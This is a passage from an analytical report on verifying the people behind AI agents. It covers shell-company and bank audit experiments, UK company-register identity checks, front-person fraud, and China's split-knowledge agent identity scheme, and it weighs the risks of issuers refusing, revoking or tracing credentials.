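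He and colleagues wrote before the system's public launch, so they have no figures on how many fronts it attracts. But they note that every real-name registration system has produced a market in verified accounts, and they assume this one will too.

### Buying a company without giving a name

A swindler who can buy a company without identifying himself may not need another person as a front. Such shell companies, which do no real business, have often hidden stolen money. Sharman (2014), in *Global Shell Games*, cites a review of 213 cases of large-scale corruption, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

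The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy it was to buy a shell company. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports both rounds of the experiment. In the first round, in 2010 and 2011, the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and emailed almost 3,800 firms that set up companies for customers. They found the firms mainly through web searches, since no complete list exists. Each consultant gave reasons for wanting a company, such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the firm required.

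The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the firm demanded a certified copy of a government photo ID, partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it wanted no photo ID. They made 7,146 approaches and got replies to about 39% of them. Of those replies, 22% offered a company without any photo ID, and nearly half did not insist on a certified copy.

Rich countries did badly. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 10 firms in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, before one offered a company without asking for ID. The average was 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. American firms seldom replied, but over 40% of those that did reply did not ask for ID.

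Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, looked at about 2,200 requests that seemed to come from rich countries with little corruption. Among firms that replied, 36% in tax havens, 51% in OECD countries and 56% in developing countries failed to require certified ID. Whether OECD or developing countries did better depends on how strict a check one expects, but tax havens did best either way.

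A likely reason is that tax havens earn much of their income from forming companies for foreigners, and a FATF blacklisting would threaten that business. This suggests that outside pressure can improve an issuer that depends on foreign customers.

### What happened when the customer looked dangerous

The researchers varied the emails at random, so any consistent difference between the groups must come from the wording or the customer's supposed background. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, gives the figures for firms outside the United States as shares of all emails sent.

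| Customer | Offered a company without photo ID | Asked for certified ID | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a rich country with little corruption | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Mentions FATF's identification rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Mentions the rule and possible penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offers to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Works in government procurement in a corrupt country | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
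| Comes from a country associated with terrorism and works for a charity in Saudi Arabia | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

Firms offered to serve the apparently corrupt official without ID about as often as they did the harmless customer, and they asked him for certified ID less often. The customer with apparent links to terrorism got fewer offers without ID, mostly because fewer firms answered him. Among firms that replied, the share wanting no ID fell only from about 16% to 13%.

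Telling firms about the law made little difference overall, although Allred and colleagues found that firms in tax havens did respond. About 70% of firms in a later survey did not know the international standards. When the researchers falsely told some US firms that the tax authority enforced the identification rule, offers without ID fell from 11.1% of emails to 7.6%. Firms seem more likely to follow a rule when they believe that an authority they already fear will enforce it.

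A firm that offered a company by email might have become stricter before completing the sale. Sharman had tested this in an earlier study by pursuing 45 firms to the final step, and none changed its requirements. Most firms' failure to reply is harder to interpret. Some may have ignored requests that looked suspicious, but many probably never answer foreigners.

The second round, in 2020 and 2021, showed no improvement. Offers without ID rose from 8.7% of approaches to 10%, and demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Findley and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because the two samples contained different firms, but it at least suggests that a decade of new rules had not solved the problem. FATF's country ratings are also a poor guide to practice. Allred and colleagues found that a country's rating on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in how its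 firms behaved.

### Banks and the wrong passport

A swindler usually also needs a bank account for his company. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) describes how the same three researchers registered real companies in several countries and asked about 5,000 banks to open accounts for them. They chose places such as New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands and Papua New Guinea to suggest different levels of risk. The banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7%.

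FATF tells banks to examine riskier customers more closely. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. Banks were somewhat more likely to turn away a customer linked to Pakistan or one who insisted on secrecy, but they did not ask for more proof of identity. The amount of business on offer, from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that bank staff follow a standard procedure instead of judging each customer.

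The most troubling result for agents is that about a third of the bank replies that required ID did not specify that it had to be the owner's. The emails to the banks came from research assistants who represented the companies but did not own them, so a bank could verify an assistant's passport perfectly and still not know whose account it was. The same could happen to a supplier whose software asks an agent for "a verified person" and accepts whoever signed the mandate.

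### Who really owns a company

A company register traditionally lists directors and shareholders, who may be nominees. Many countries therefore also make companies name their beneficial owners, the people behind any nominees. Banks already have to identify these owners. Britain calls them people with significant control. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), they may hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, be able to appoint or remove its directors, or influence its main decisions in some other way.

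Companies House, which runs the British register, at first required no proof of any of this. One company's registered owner was "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven". Since 18 November 2025, directors have had to verify their identity before forming a company, and the company's controllers must do so within 14 days. People already on the register had deadlines spread over roughly the following year.

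About 90% of live companies have now complied with identity verification requirements, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The checks have covered more than 12 million appointments and led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data. Salvador (2026) reports in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* that compliance stood at 88.1% on 11 November, with another 11.4% on the way to compliance or enforcement.

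This should remove invented people and make stolen identities harder to use. But the mechanic would pass, because he exists and agreed to be listed. The check establishes that he is a real person, but the claim that he controls the company still rests on what he and the company declare. A swindler could also split the shares among five fronts with 20% each, so that nobody holds more than 25%. The law would still require the company to name him if he gave the orders, but he would not appear on the register unless someone reported him.

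People may verify their identity through a government website or an authorised company-service firm. The researchers tested firms in this trade, and Britain's did especially poorly in the first round. Authorisation lets the government punish careless firms, so they may do better now, but no one has yet run a comparable experiment under the new rules.

In the United States, states register companies, and most do not ask who ultimately owns them. A law passed in 2021 was supposed to fill this gap by making about 32 million companies report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, even those with foreign owners. Companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a state still had to report, but they did not have to name American owners.

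### Company records behind an agent's credential

GLEIF proposes a chain of credentials from company to officer to agent. In the mechanic's case, every link would be accurate and the chain would end at him. The company identifier's records may name a parent company that includes the firm in its accounts, but they don't identify the individual who controls the group. A Delaware company's credential could lead to a valid registration and an authorised officer without any official record of the owner.

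The pump manufacturer should therefore not assume that a verified company has a known owner. A credential could help by recording separately whether anyone has checked that the beneficial owner exists, whether anyone has looked for evidence that this person controls the company, and when. For most companies, it would show that nobody has looked for evidence of control. The manufacturer could still accept small or prepaid orders from these companies, and ask for bank references or audited accounts before shipping forty pumps on credit.

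This would also avoid penalising countries for being poor. A poor country's register that sends someone to visit each new company may learn more about who controls it than a rich country's register that checks passports online.

### North Korean workers under American names

Employers have already had this problem with human workers. North Korea sends thousands of IT workers abroad or has them work remotely under other people's identities, and takes most of their wages. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that they earned the country $250 million to $600 million a year.

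In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who supplied identities and accounts to overseas workers, received a five-year sentence in February 2026. Prosecutors said he had managed as many as 871 identities, which gives some idea of the size of the market in verified accounts.

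In November 2025 the Justice Department announced that three American men had pleaded guilty to letting overseas workers use their identities. Unlike the victims in the Chapman case, these men had agreed to the arrangement, which made them straw principals. The employers had paid about $1.28 million in salaries, and the three men had received just over $59,000 between them, or less than 5%. An employer who verified their documents would have found nothing wrong with the names, but the flow of the wages showed who was doing the jobs.

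### Certificates for front companies

Software makers sign their programs so that a user's computer can check who published them and whether anyone has altered them since. An issuer checks a company's official records before giving it a code-signing certificate. Criminals who spread malware have stolen other firms' signing keys, impersonated real companies, and obtained certificates through front companies. An issuer may check a front company's records correctly and still give a certificate to a criminal.

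*Issued for Abuse* (Kozák et al., 2018), a study of this trade, found that by 2017 buying certificates from underground sellers had overtaken other ways of getting them. The issuer can revoke a certificate once someone detects the harmful program, but the seller can supply another in a new company's name. Windows therefore also checks the track record of a program and its publisher, and may warn users when either is new. This check resembles the manufacturer's low credit limit for new traders and doesn't depend on finding out who owns the company, but it also delays honest new publishers.

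### Checking that the front is still there

One remedy is to make principals prove their presence more than once, for example every year or before an unusually large order. This works best when a front has sold his account and disappeared, because the buyer can't pass a facial check in his place. A front who remains available can charge for each appearance, like the one in the table who wanted $20.

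Repeating the check for every agent would burden honest users. GLEIF expects agents to work in groups, many only for short tasks, and warns that credentials will be hard to manage if a third party has to approve each one. A trader whose agent creates ten helpers to compare prices should not have to look into a camera ten times. It makes more sense to repeat the check when the agent asks to do something riskier, such as raising its credit limit.

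Even then, the check shows only that the mechanic is present. A short conversation may show whether he runs the company. If he can't say what it sells or why it needs forty pumps, he probably doesn't. A well-prepared front could answer, but an instigator would have to find and train one, which costs more than $500.

### Limiting what one person can answer for

Capping the number of agents per principal makes each front less useful, but the cap is easy to evade if sub-agents share their parent's key and count as one. It would also hamper a large company with thousands of honest agents. The manufacturer would do better to cap the total credit it gives each principal across all agents. If a person with no trading history can have only two unpaid pumps at a time, a swindler needs twenty fronts to get forty pumps. At $500 per front, he would spend $10,000, or half the value of the pumps.

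The manufacturer can enforce this cap on its own orders. To stop one front from getting two pumps from each of fifty suppliers, somebody has to add up the front's orders across all of them. He et al. note that one body in the Chinese system can already link all of a person's agents into a single profile, and they count this as a drawback for privacy. Whoever can enforce a cap across all suppliers can also watch what people do with their agents.

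### Making the front liable

The law could hold the mechanic responsible for whatever his agent does. This would deter many people from lending their names, but only if they have something to lose. Let *p* be the chance that the manufacturer pursues the front successfully, *D* the damage and *A* the assets a court could take from him. His expected loss is

*p* × min(*D*, *A*)

Suppose a front is offered $500 to lend their name to an agent and has a 50% chance of being held liable for $16,000 of damage. A front who owns $20,000 expects to lose $8,000 and should refuse, but one who owns $600 expects to lose only $300 and may accept. Instigators will therefore look for poor people, and a court order against a poor front recovers little for the victim. Criminal penalties still affect people without assets, but they can be unjust to someone who acted under threat or believed the job was real.

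Liability works better against people who lend their names for a living, and against firms that sell companies or verify company owners. They have licences and businesses to lose, and they deal with enough customers to notice a pattern. Britain has begun to punish people for letting others break its identity rules. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports its first three convictions under the new rules. The largest fine, £307, went to Marc Dillon, who had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue as a director. His conviction also covered a late company filing. A fine that small would not deter someone who lends their name for a living, though a ban from serving as a director might.

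A deposit would give the manufacturer something to collect if the front has no assets. It would also shut out honest traders who can't afford one, so it suits large orders better than first purchases.

### Following the money and the goods

Whoever is in charge normally has to collect the proceeds at some point. Investigators can start from the mechanic and ask who paid him, who received the pumps and where the money from their sale went. He et al. accept that reaching the responsible party may need such a second step outside the identity system. Tracing the proceeds has the best chance of identifying an instigator who never signed anything, but it is slow and usually needs a court or police force that can obtain records from banks and carriers.

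The manufacturer can do a small part of this before it ships the pumps. If the delivery address belongs to a business the mechanic has never mentioned, or a stranger pays the deposit, the manufacturer can ask why. There may be a good reason, since relatives often pay for each other and traders share warehouses. But if the manufacturer waits until the invoice is thirty days old, the swindler may already have sold the pumps for cash.

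## When the issuer is a threat to the person it identifies

Most of the remedies so far protect the pump manufacturer from false or borrowed names, but they do little for a trader whose own government wants to harm him. Secret police can trace a critic through the same link that a manufacturer would use to trace a swindler, and an office that vouches for the trader can stop doing so.

An issuer has three powers over the people it identifies. It can refuse to issue or renew a credential, revoke a credential before it expires, and trace an agent's identifier to the legal identity of its principal or help someone else do so. An issuer that never used these powers would be useless to the manufacturer, because it would accept impostors, leave stolen keys valid and let swindlers disappear. The difficulty is limiting the powers to preventing those harms.

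### Passports withheld from critics abroad

In September 2023 the president of Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko, banned embassies and consulates from issuing passports. Belarusians abroad whose passports expire have to go home for new ones, and those who opposed the government risk arrest there. The foreign ministry was still sending people home for passports in August 2026. BelTA's *MFA clarifies entry and exit rules for Belarusians holding foreign citizenship* (2026) explains that a citizen without a valid passport can ask a consulate for a certificate of return, which allows one entry into Belarus but does not allow the holder to leave again.

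Meduza's *Russians abroad are losing access to passport renewals and other consular services* (2026) describes Sergei, a 38-year-old importer of household goods who left Minsk for Poland in late 2021. His passport expired at the end of 2023, and he won't go back because he has heard of people being detained on the way. A leasing company refused to rent his business a car, so he and his wife put the contract in her name. A bank would accept two Polish documents instead of his passport, but one of them, his residence permit, had also expired. He says a new permit for a business owner takes about three years. He also can't get a power of attorney to sell his property in Belarus.

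The car contract shows that refusing honest people also harms relying parties. It gives those people a reason to use someone else's name, which makes it harder to spot the straw principals who do the same to commit fraud.

In the summer of 2026, Russia introduced a more selective rule that denies all consular services to Russians abroad convicted in absentia under any article of the criminal code. It also covers people fined for "discrediting the army", for failing to label themselves a "foreign agent", or for working with an "undesirable organization". Many of them will have to choose between returning to serve a sentence and living abroad unable to renew their passports.

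Other governments have cancelled valid passports. In June 2024, Hong Kong cancelled those of six activists living in Britain. Turkey allegedly misused Interpol's database, with much the same effect.

Host countries can weaken an issuer's power to refuse documents. Poland gives Belarusians a free travel document, but it lasts only a year and must be used with a residence permit. Cyprus has granted and renewed residence permits for Belarusians with expired passports since May 2026, according to Meduza's *Cyprus starts granting residency to Belarusians with expired passports* (2026). This is sensible because a passport's expiry doesn't affect whether the name in it is right. But exiles then depend on the host country's bureaucracy as well. Pozirk's *Belarusians in Poland in legal limbo because of Minsk’s policies, local bureaucracy* (2026) attributes that limbo partly to Poland's tightening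 procedures.

### A livelihood that runs through agents

Suppose a translator has fled a country like Belarus and earns her living through an AI agent. The agent answers enquiries, agrees on prices, signs contracts and sends invoices. Her clients' software accepts the agent because its credential is based on her passport.

If the translator's government refuses to renew her credential, every client's software will reject her agent once the credential expires. Sergei could look for a more flexible company, and the next one he tried did not ask for his passport, but the translator's clients may all use the same software with the same rule. If her government revokes the credential, she loses all her clients at once, perhaps with work half finished and invoices unpaid. If it traces the agent's activity, it may learn that she translated a pamphlet for the opposition, and it can then threaten her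 relatives at home.

She would also have less time to prepare than Sergei, whose passport stayed valid for two years after he left. If credentials last *L* days and their expiry dates are spread evenly, an issuer that suddenly stops renewing them leaves holders with an average of *L*/2 days before their credentials expire.

| Lifetime of the credential | Average time left |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years |
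| 1 year | 6 months |
| 47 days | 3 weeks |
| 1 day | 12 hours |

When credentials are short-lived, an issuer can therefore invalidate one almost as quickly by refusing to renew it as by revoking it. Splitting the credential, as suggested earlier for companies, would also protect the translator, provided that the state-issued part lasts for years.

### How China's system divides the knowledge

China's planned identity layer for agents is meant to limit tracing through what He and colleagues call "split-knowledge binding". One government agency knows only the person, another knows only the agent, and a shared reference number links their records.

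The Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, holds the names through its national online identity service. The State Information Center, a public institution under the state planning commission, holds the records of agents and owns a majority of the joint venture that runs this part of the system. CNNIC, the .cn registry, gives each agent an address that looks like an email address.

An invented designer named Lin would bind an agent as follows:

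1. Lin opens the State Information Center's app, which sends her to the police service. The service checks her identity and her face.
2. The police service tells the State Information Center that she is a real person and gives it a reference number, such as 7F3K. Other organisations that use the police service get different numbers for Lin, so they can't match their records with the center's.
3. The State Information Center gives Lin a decentralised identifier without learning her name.
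4. Lin installs the center's connector, a program through which her agent uses the system. The agent creates a key pair, keeps the private key and registers the public one.
5. The State Information Center issues a credential that links Lin's identifier to the agent's public key, and CNNIC gives the agent its address.

| Who holds the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Police service | Reference 7F3K belongs to Lin |
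| State Information Center | Reference 7F3K belongs to a certain identifier, agent key and agent address |
| A service that the agent has called | The agent's address, and when it called |

A company's agent goes through the same process, except that a registration check by an office of the market regulator replaces the police check. Most company names are already public, so the split matters mainly for individuals.

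Suppose Lin's agent now places an order with a supplier that accepts only agents with a verified principal. The connector uses the credential to make a fresh proof for this call. The supplier verifies and stores the proof, but doesn't receive Lin's name, reference number or identifier. The agent can also sign its messages, which gives the supplier evidence of what the agent agreed to. Suppliers can choose to accept calls without a proof.

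The agent's address is the same everywhere, so suppliers who pool their records can track it between them. The system won't give them Lin's name, but they might soon work it out from the agent's behaviour, for example if it books appointments for one household.

If the agent cheats the supplier, investigators can trace it to Lin in two steps. They order the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference, 7F3K, and then order the police service to look up the name for that reference. Only the investigators see both agencies' records.

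The State Information Center revokes by cancelling what it has issued under a reference, and nobody has to find out who Lin is for this to work. Suppliers check a fresh proof at each call, so they reject Lin's agents the next time one calls.

### What the split does not prevent

The split is an improvement on a single database. A thief or a corrupt clerk at the police service can steal names but can't learn which agents they belong to, and a thief or clerk at the State Information Center can steal the list of agents but no names. Suppliers have no names to leak or sell. The split would have been less useful in Afghanistan, where a new government took over every office and its files.

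He and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Both agencies belong to one state, which can lawfully compel them both. The law and official policy are supposed to prevent improper requests, but no technical control does. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can combine the two logs to see who traced whom. No one notifies Lin, either. Only the investigators could, because neither agency knows that it has helped to identify a person.

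The police are among the authorities allowed to trace people, and they belong to the ministry that holds the names. If they can easily search their own ministry's records, the State Information Center is the only outside obstacle to a trace.

Requiring two legal orders also gives less protection against mass tracing. If each order takes an amount of work *C*, tracing people one at a time takes 2*C* per person. A state whose law allowed bulk orders could demand both complete lists, match them by reference number, and identify *n* people with 2*C*/*n* of work each. With a million people on the lists, the work per person would be close to nothing. Officials could also use the lists to start from a critic's name and find all of his agents, although the published procedure runs only from agent to person.

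Even at its best, the split restrains only one of the three powers.

| Power | Who has to act | Does the split restrain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse Lin a credential | The police service alone, by failing her identity check | No |
| Revoke the credentials of an agent's owner | The State Information Center alone | No |
| Trace an agent to Lin | Both agencies | Yes, unless the state compels both |

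Revocation is the most worrying of these for someone whose livelihood depends on her agents, because all of Lin's agents share one reference and the State Information Center can cut them all off at once. Under the rules, it may do so only on a formal request from an authorised government agency, but it has the technical means to act without one. According to He and colleagues, it is still unsettled which agencies may make a request, whether a block would cancel existing credentials or only prevent new ones, how Lin could appeal, and whether anyone will publish figures.

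Because owners are anonymous to suppliers, a supplier that bans a dishonest agent can't recognise the next agent from the same owner, so only the State Information Center can keep the owner out. Giving each agent its own reference would limit the danger of this central power and stop the center from seeing all of Lin's agents as one profile. But a swindler with many agents would be harder to trace or block.

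Some honest people will be refused a credential because they fail the facial check, and facial recognition makes more errors with some groups than with others. Registering an agent is voluntary under present law, so they could still run one without a credential, but this helps them less as more services demand one. The police service is also officially voluntary, yet it has spread quickly. *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全* (管, 2026) gives ministry figures showing that 40 million people had enrolled after a year and had used the service 280 million times. The six largest state banks had connected to it, and 25 laws, regulations and policy documents referred to it.

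### Whether the system has launched

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the public launch would come in the third quarter. It is unclear whether it did. Chinese news reports from the following months cover several other identity schemes for agents.

China has issued seven national guidance documents on how agents connect to each other. They provide for unified identity checks and full traceability, according to 赵's report for the Xinhua news agency, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (2026). An official cited in SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) says they are meant to fill a gap, since there is no international consensus on managing agents' identities. By late July, more than 2,000 agents had received identity codes under them, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

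Two more schemes appeared in October. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reports that CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud opened a platform that, like Agent Name Service, relies on domain names, two certificates and a public log. 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, began a trial of its own identity network. CNNIC is now a partner in two schemes, and it isn't clear which one Chinese suppliers will demand.

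Outsiders cannot inspect or reproduce the split-knowledge system, so the only evidence that the State Information Center never receives a name comes from the people who built and run the system. The lead author, Yifan He, is chief executive of a company that helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture. The team has promised to publish results after the launch, including unfavourable ones, though the government may withhold some figures or release them only as ranges. The team hopes to publish the number of traces, but has warned that a low number could mean that the system deters crime, that few people use it, or that it is new.

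### Three ways to protect a name

China's system is a form of state escrow. In escrow, a third party holds something, here a name, and releases it only under set conditions. He and colleagues compare China's system with two alternatives.

User-held credentials, such as those in the European Union's digital identity wallet, let people decide each time what to reveal. The translator could prove that she is a qualified adult without giving her name, and no agency would hold a list linking her to her agent. But a swindler can also withhold his name, and then his victims have no way to find it out. Choosing what to reveal each time is also impractical when an agent makes thousands of decisions.

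User-held credentials can be less private than they look. EU law forbids issuers from tracking how people use the wallet, but in the formats the EU currently plans to use, a credential carries the same issuer signature every time its holder presents it. If a relying party passes that signature to the issuer, the issuer can recognise it and learn where the holder used the credential. This criticism comes from people who built a competing system, but it concerns a technical property that others can check.

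In a threshold scheme, several parties have to cooperate to reveal a name. A simple version uses a straight line. Suppose Lin's name is stored as the number 17. The system picks a random slope, say 5, and gives each of three parties one point on the line

*y* = 17 + 5*x*

The parties receive 22 (for *x* = 1), 27 (for *x* = 2) and 32 (for *x* = 3). One party alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through its point could have any value at *x* = 0. Any two parties can draw the line and find the secret, 17, at *x* = 0. With other curves, a scheme can require any *k* of *n* parties to recover the secret.

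He and colleagues concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than their own. The size of the advantage depends on how many parties there are and how independent they are. For example, each party might have a 20% chance of giving in to an improper request and a 90% chance of being available for a proper one, independently of the others.

| Who must cooperate | Improper request succeeds | Proper request succeeds |
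|---|---|---|
| Both of two parties | 4% | 81% |
| Any three of five | 6% | 99% |
| Any four of five | 0.7% | 92% |

Requiring four of five parties to approve a trace is better than requiring both of two, because more parties must collude to misuse it and one can be unavailable without blocking it. But if one government appoints all five and can order them all to comply, the additional parties add no protection. Placing them in different countries would help, though it would make traces slower and keys harder to manage and replace.

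The next table compares what each design does about the main threats.

| Threat | User-held credentials | State escrow | Threshold scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier or platform misuses the name | The user can withhold it | The supplier never gets it | The supplier never gets it |
| The state traces a critic | Hard, unless the issuer can recognise its signature | Possible with both agencies | Possible only with enough parties |
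| The state refuses or revokes a credential | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| A swindler won't identify himself | The victim is stuck | Investigators can trace him | Investigators can trace him if enough parties respond |

He and colleagues recommend state escrow where people have most to fear from companies, because it keeps names away from those companies, and self-held credentials where people have most to fear from the state. If courts don't effectively control the tracing authority, they advise "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to judge whether courts in China have that control. A person in China who fears the state can decide about escrow without that judgment, since He and colleagues accept that the state can lawfully obtain her name.

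The advice is sound, but it covers only who learns the name. If the translator's government is her only issuer, it can cut her off under any of the three designs.

### Tracing requests from other countries

A further problem arises when an agent's principal and its victim are in different countries. Suppose courts control the police in country X but not in country Y, and Y asks X to trace an agent. He and colleagues conclude that X must refuse unless the request meets X's own standards of due process, and they predict that the agent economy will split along this line. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

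1. Answering the request means giving a person's name to Y.
2. Y's courts can't be relied on to stop its officials from misusing the name.
3. A state under the rule of law should not expose people to that danger.
4. X should therefore refuse, unless the request meets its own standards.
5. Businesses won't deal with agents whose principals they can't reach.
6. Agent commerce will therefore divide between countries like X and countries like Y.

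X does not always have to reveal the name. If the pump manufacturer is in Y and a swindler in X has taken its pumps, the manufacturer mainly wants its $20,000. A court in X could examine the signed order, have the agent traced, make the swindler pay, and send the money to Y without saying who paid. This would be too expensive for a $50 debt but is practical for a large one. This approach doesn't work when Y wants to prosecute someone.

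The danger of misuse also varies from case to case. Courts that convict any critic the government accuses may still rule fairly on unpaid invoices. But X can't rely on the name of the offence, because Y chooses the charge. Russia's consular ban, for example, applies to convictions under any article of the criminal code, so a conviction on a false fraud charge would trigger it just as a conviction for criticising the army would. X should look for evidence of a real victim, such as a signed order and a shipping record from a carrier outside Y.

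Refusing trace requests can also harm people. In the Chinese design, private parties can never trace an agent themselves, so a victim can learn who cheated him only through a lawful trace. He et al. accept this limitation to protect privacy. If X refuses Y's requests, the manufacturer cannot find out who cheated it, even though it isn't responsible for its government's conduct. Swindlers in X may then choose victims in Y because it is safe. Still, wrongly revealing a name can lead to a critic's imprisonment or death, while wrongly refusing a request usually costs the victim money. This difference justifies a strict standard for requests that might be political, but not refusing every request, particularly when an agent has helped to injure someone.

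The prediction that trade will divide depends on how much businesses rely on tracing. With a profit of *G* on a paid order and a loss of *L* on an unpaid one, the manufacturer's limit in the earlier example was 20% dishonest customers. If tracing lets it recover a share *ρ* of its losses, the limit rises to

*G* / [*G* + (1 − *ρ*)*L*]

If the seller recovers half its losses, it can sell on credit to groups in which up to 33% of customers are dishonest. If tracing requests were refused, that limit would fall to 20%, so the seller would stop selling on credit only to groups between the two limits. It could still sell on credit to more honest groups, and to anyone who paid in advance. For the lender in the same example, the limit would fall from about 2% to 1%. Lending across the line would suffer more than trade in goods, but judging by these figures, the division would probably be partial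 rather than complete.

He and colleagues say that future agreements between countries to recognise each other's agent identities will show whether the prediction is right. No such agreements exist yet, and they may be hard to interpret when they do, because countries also choose partners for other reasons. China is planning Russian and Arabic versions of its agent standards and wants to promote them in Southeast Asia, 第一财经 reports. If countries that adopt the Chinese standards recognise each other's agents, the reason may be compatible software rather than similar courts. The prediction would have clearer support if a country used the same software as Y and traded heavily with it, but still refused its tracing requests.

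Y can also get around a refusal by requiring every foreign agent to register with Y's own issuer before doing business in Y. A trader in X who wanted customers in Y would then have to give Y her name directly.

The refugee translator is in a weaker position than that trader. If she lives in X but the country she fled issued her agent's credential, that country already has her name and doesn't need to ask X for it. X's refusal to share her name protects her only if her agent uses a credential from X or another issuer she can trust.

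## Combining evidence from several issuers

The refugee translator is exposed to her home government because her clients' software accepts only that government as an issuer for her agent. The pump manufacturer is vulnerable to a careless company register, because any false company the register approves will pass the manufacturer's check. Both would depend less on any one authority if relying parties combined evidence from several. A relying party can list *n* issuers and accept anyone for whom at least *k* of them vouch, where *k* can range from 1, so that any one issuer is enough, to *n*, so that all must agree.

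### What each rule gains and costs

Suppose, for illustration, that each issuer passes 10% of impostors and refuses 20% of honest people. Suppose also that the issuers' mistakes are independent, so fooling one doesn't make it easier to fool the next.

If the manufacturer requires two issuers to both vouch for someone, it accepts only 10% × 10% = 1% of impostors. But it also accepts only 80% × 80% = 64% of honest people and refuses the other 36%. If either issuer is enough, the manufacturer refuses only 20% × 20% = 4% of honest people. But it accepts 19% of impostors, because both issuers catch an impostor only 90% × 90% = 81% of the time.

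Requiring any two of three avoids the worst of both. If each issuer accepts a person with probability *a*, at least two of three accept with probability

3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³

This comes to 2.8% for an impostor (*a* = 0.1) and about 90% for an honest person (*a* = 0.8).

| Rule | Impostors accepted | Honest people refused | Corrupt issuers needed to admit an impostor | Hostile issuers needed to shut someone out |
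|---|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer | 10% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Both of two | 1% | 36% | 2 | 1 |
| Either of two | 19% | 4% | 1 | 2 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 6% | 3 | 3 |

The last two columns follow from counting issuers. Admitting an impostor takes *k* corrupt issuers, and excluding an honest person takes *n* − *k* + 1 hostile ones. Requiring both of two issuers would therefore make the translator's position worse, because either one could cut her off. The manufacturer could accept any one issuer for a small order and require two of three before shipping forty pumps on credit.

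These rules assume that people can apply to all the listed issuers. A trader who can reach only two of the three has to satisfy both, and one who can reach only one fails however honest he is. Every extra issuer that knows the translator's name and her agent can also reveal the link. Adding issuers therefore makes tracing easier, whereas in a threshold scheme for revealing names, tracing gets harder as more parties have to consent.

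### When issuers share a source

Two issuers that rely on the same birth register will both accept an impostor whose false birth the register has recorded. Suppose this happens with 5% of impostors, and that the issuers judge the other 95% independently, as before. Requiring both then passes

5% + 95% × 1% ≈ 6%

instead of 1%. Adding more issuers that use the same register hardly helps.

| Issuers that must all agree | Impostors accepted if independent | Impostors accepted with the shared register | Honest people refused |
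|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 20% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 49% |

Adding the third issuer reduces false acceptances by less than one percentage point, but the manufacturer loses another 13% of its honest customers. Missing records can cause several issuers to refuse the same honest people. If 10% of honest people have no birth certificate and both issuers demand one, a policy that accepts proof from either issuer will turn away about 14% of honest people instead of 4%.

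An auditor with a list of known impostors could test for a shared source directly. In the example, each issuer passes 14.5% of all impostors, but it passes 41% of those who have already fooled the other. If the issuers were independent, the two rates would be the same. Known impostors are scarce, however, so the manufacturer will usually have to judge from how the issuers work. It can ask:

1. Which documents did each issuer require, and who issued those documents?
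2. Could one bribed official or one stolen key produce both credentials?
3. Could one government order both issuers to vouch for someone, or to refuse?
4. Once an impostor has the first credential, what must he still do to get the second?

The fourth is the most useful because it measures what the second credential adds. The second adds nothing if someone can get it just by showing the first at a counter.

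### What other issuers know at first hand

Many organisations besides registers and passport offices could vouch for a trader or a translator. Most take the person's name from a state document but learn other things about the person first-hand.

| Issuer | What it can observe itself | What it often copies |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Years of payments in and out of an account | Name and date of birth from an official ID |
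| Telephone company | How long a number has been in use | Name, where the law requires ID to buy a SIM card |
| Employer | That someone does a certain job and draws a wage | Name and right to work |
| University | That someone attended classes and passed examinations | Name and earlier school records |
| UN refugee agency | That the person's face or iris matches the one it registered | Name from home-country papers, if the refugee has any |
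| Diaspora association | That members know the person's family or home town | Name from an old passport |
| Foreign government | Years of residence and tax payments, and its own fingerprint records | Name and nationality from the home country's passport |

If a bank, an employer and a telephone company all give the same name for a trader, their agreement may be only one piece of evidence, because all three may have copied the same identity card. Nigeria's banks must link every account to an official number, so a Nigerian account can't confirm a name independently of the state. Telephone companies would also have no record of adults who can't buy a SIM card because they have no ID.

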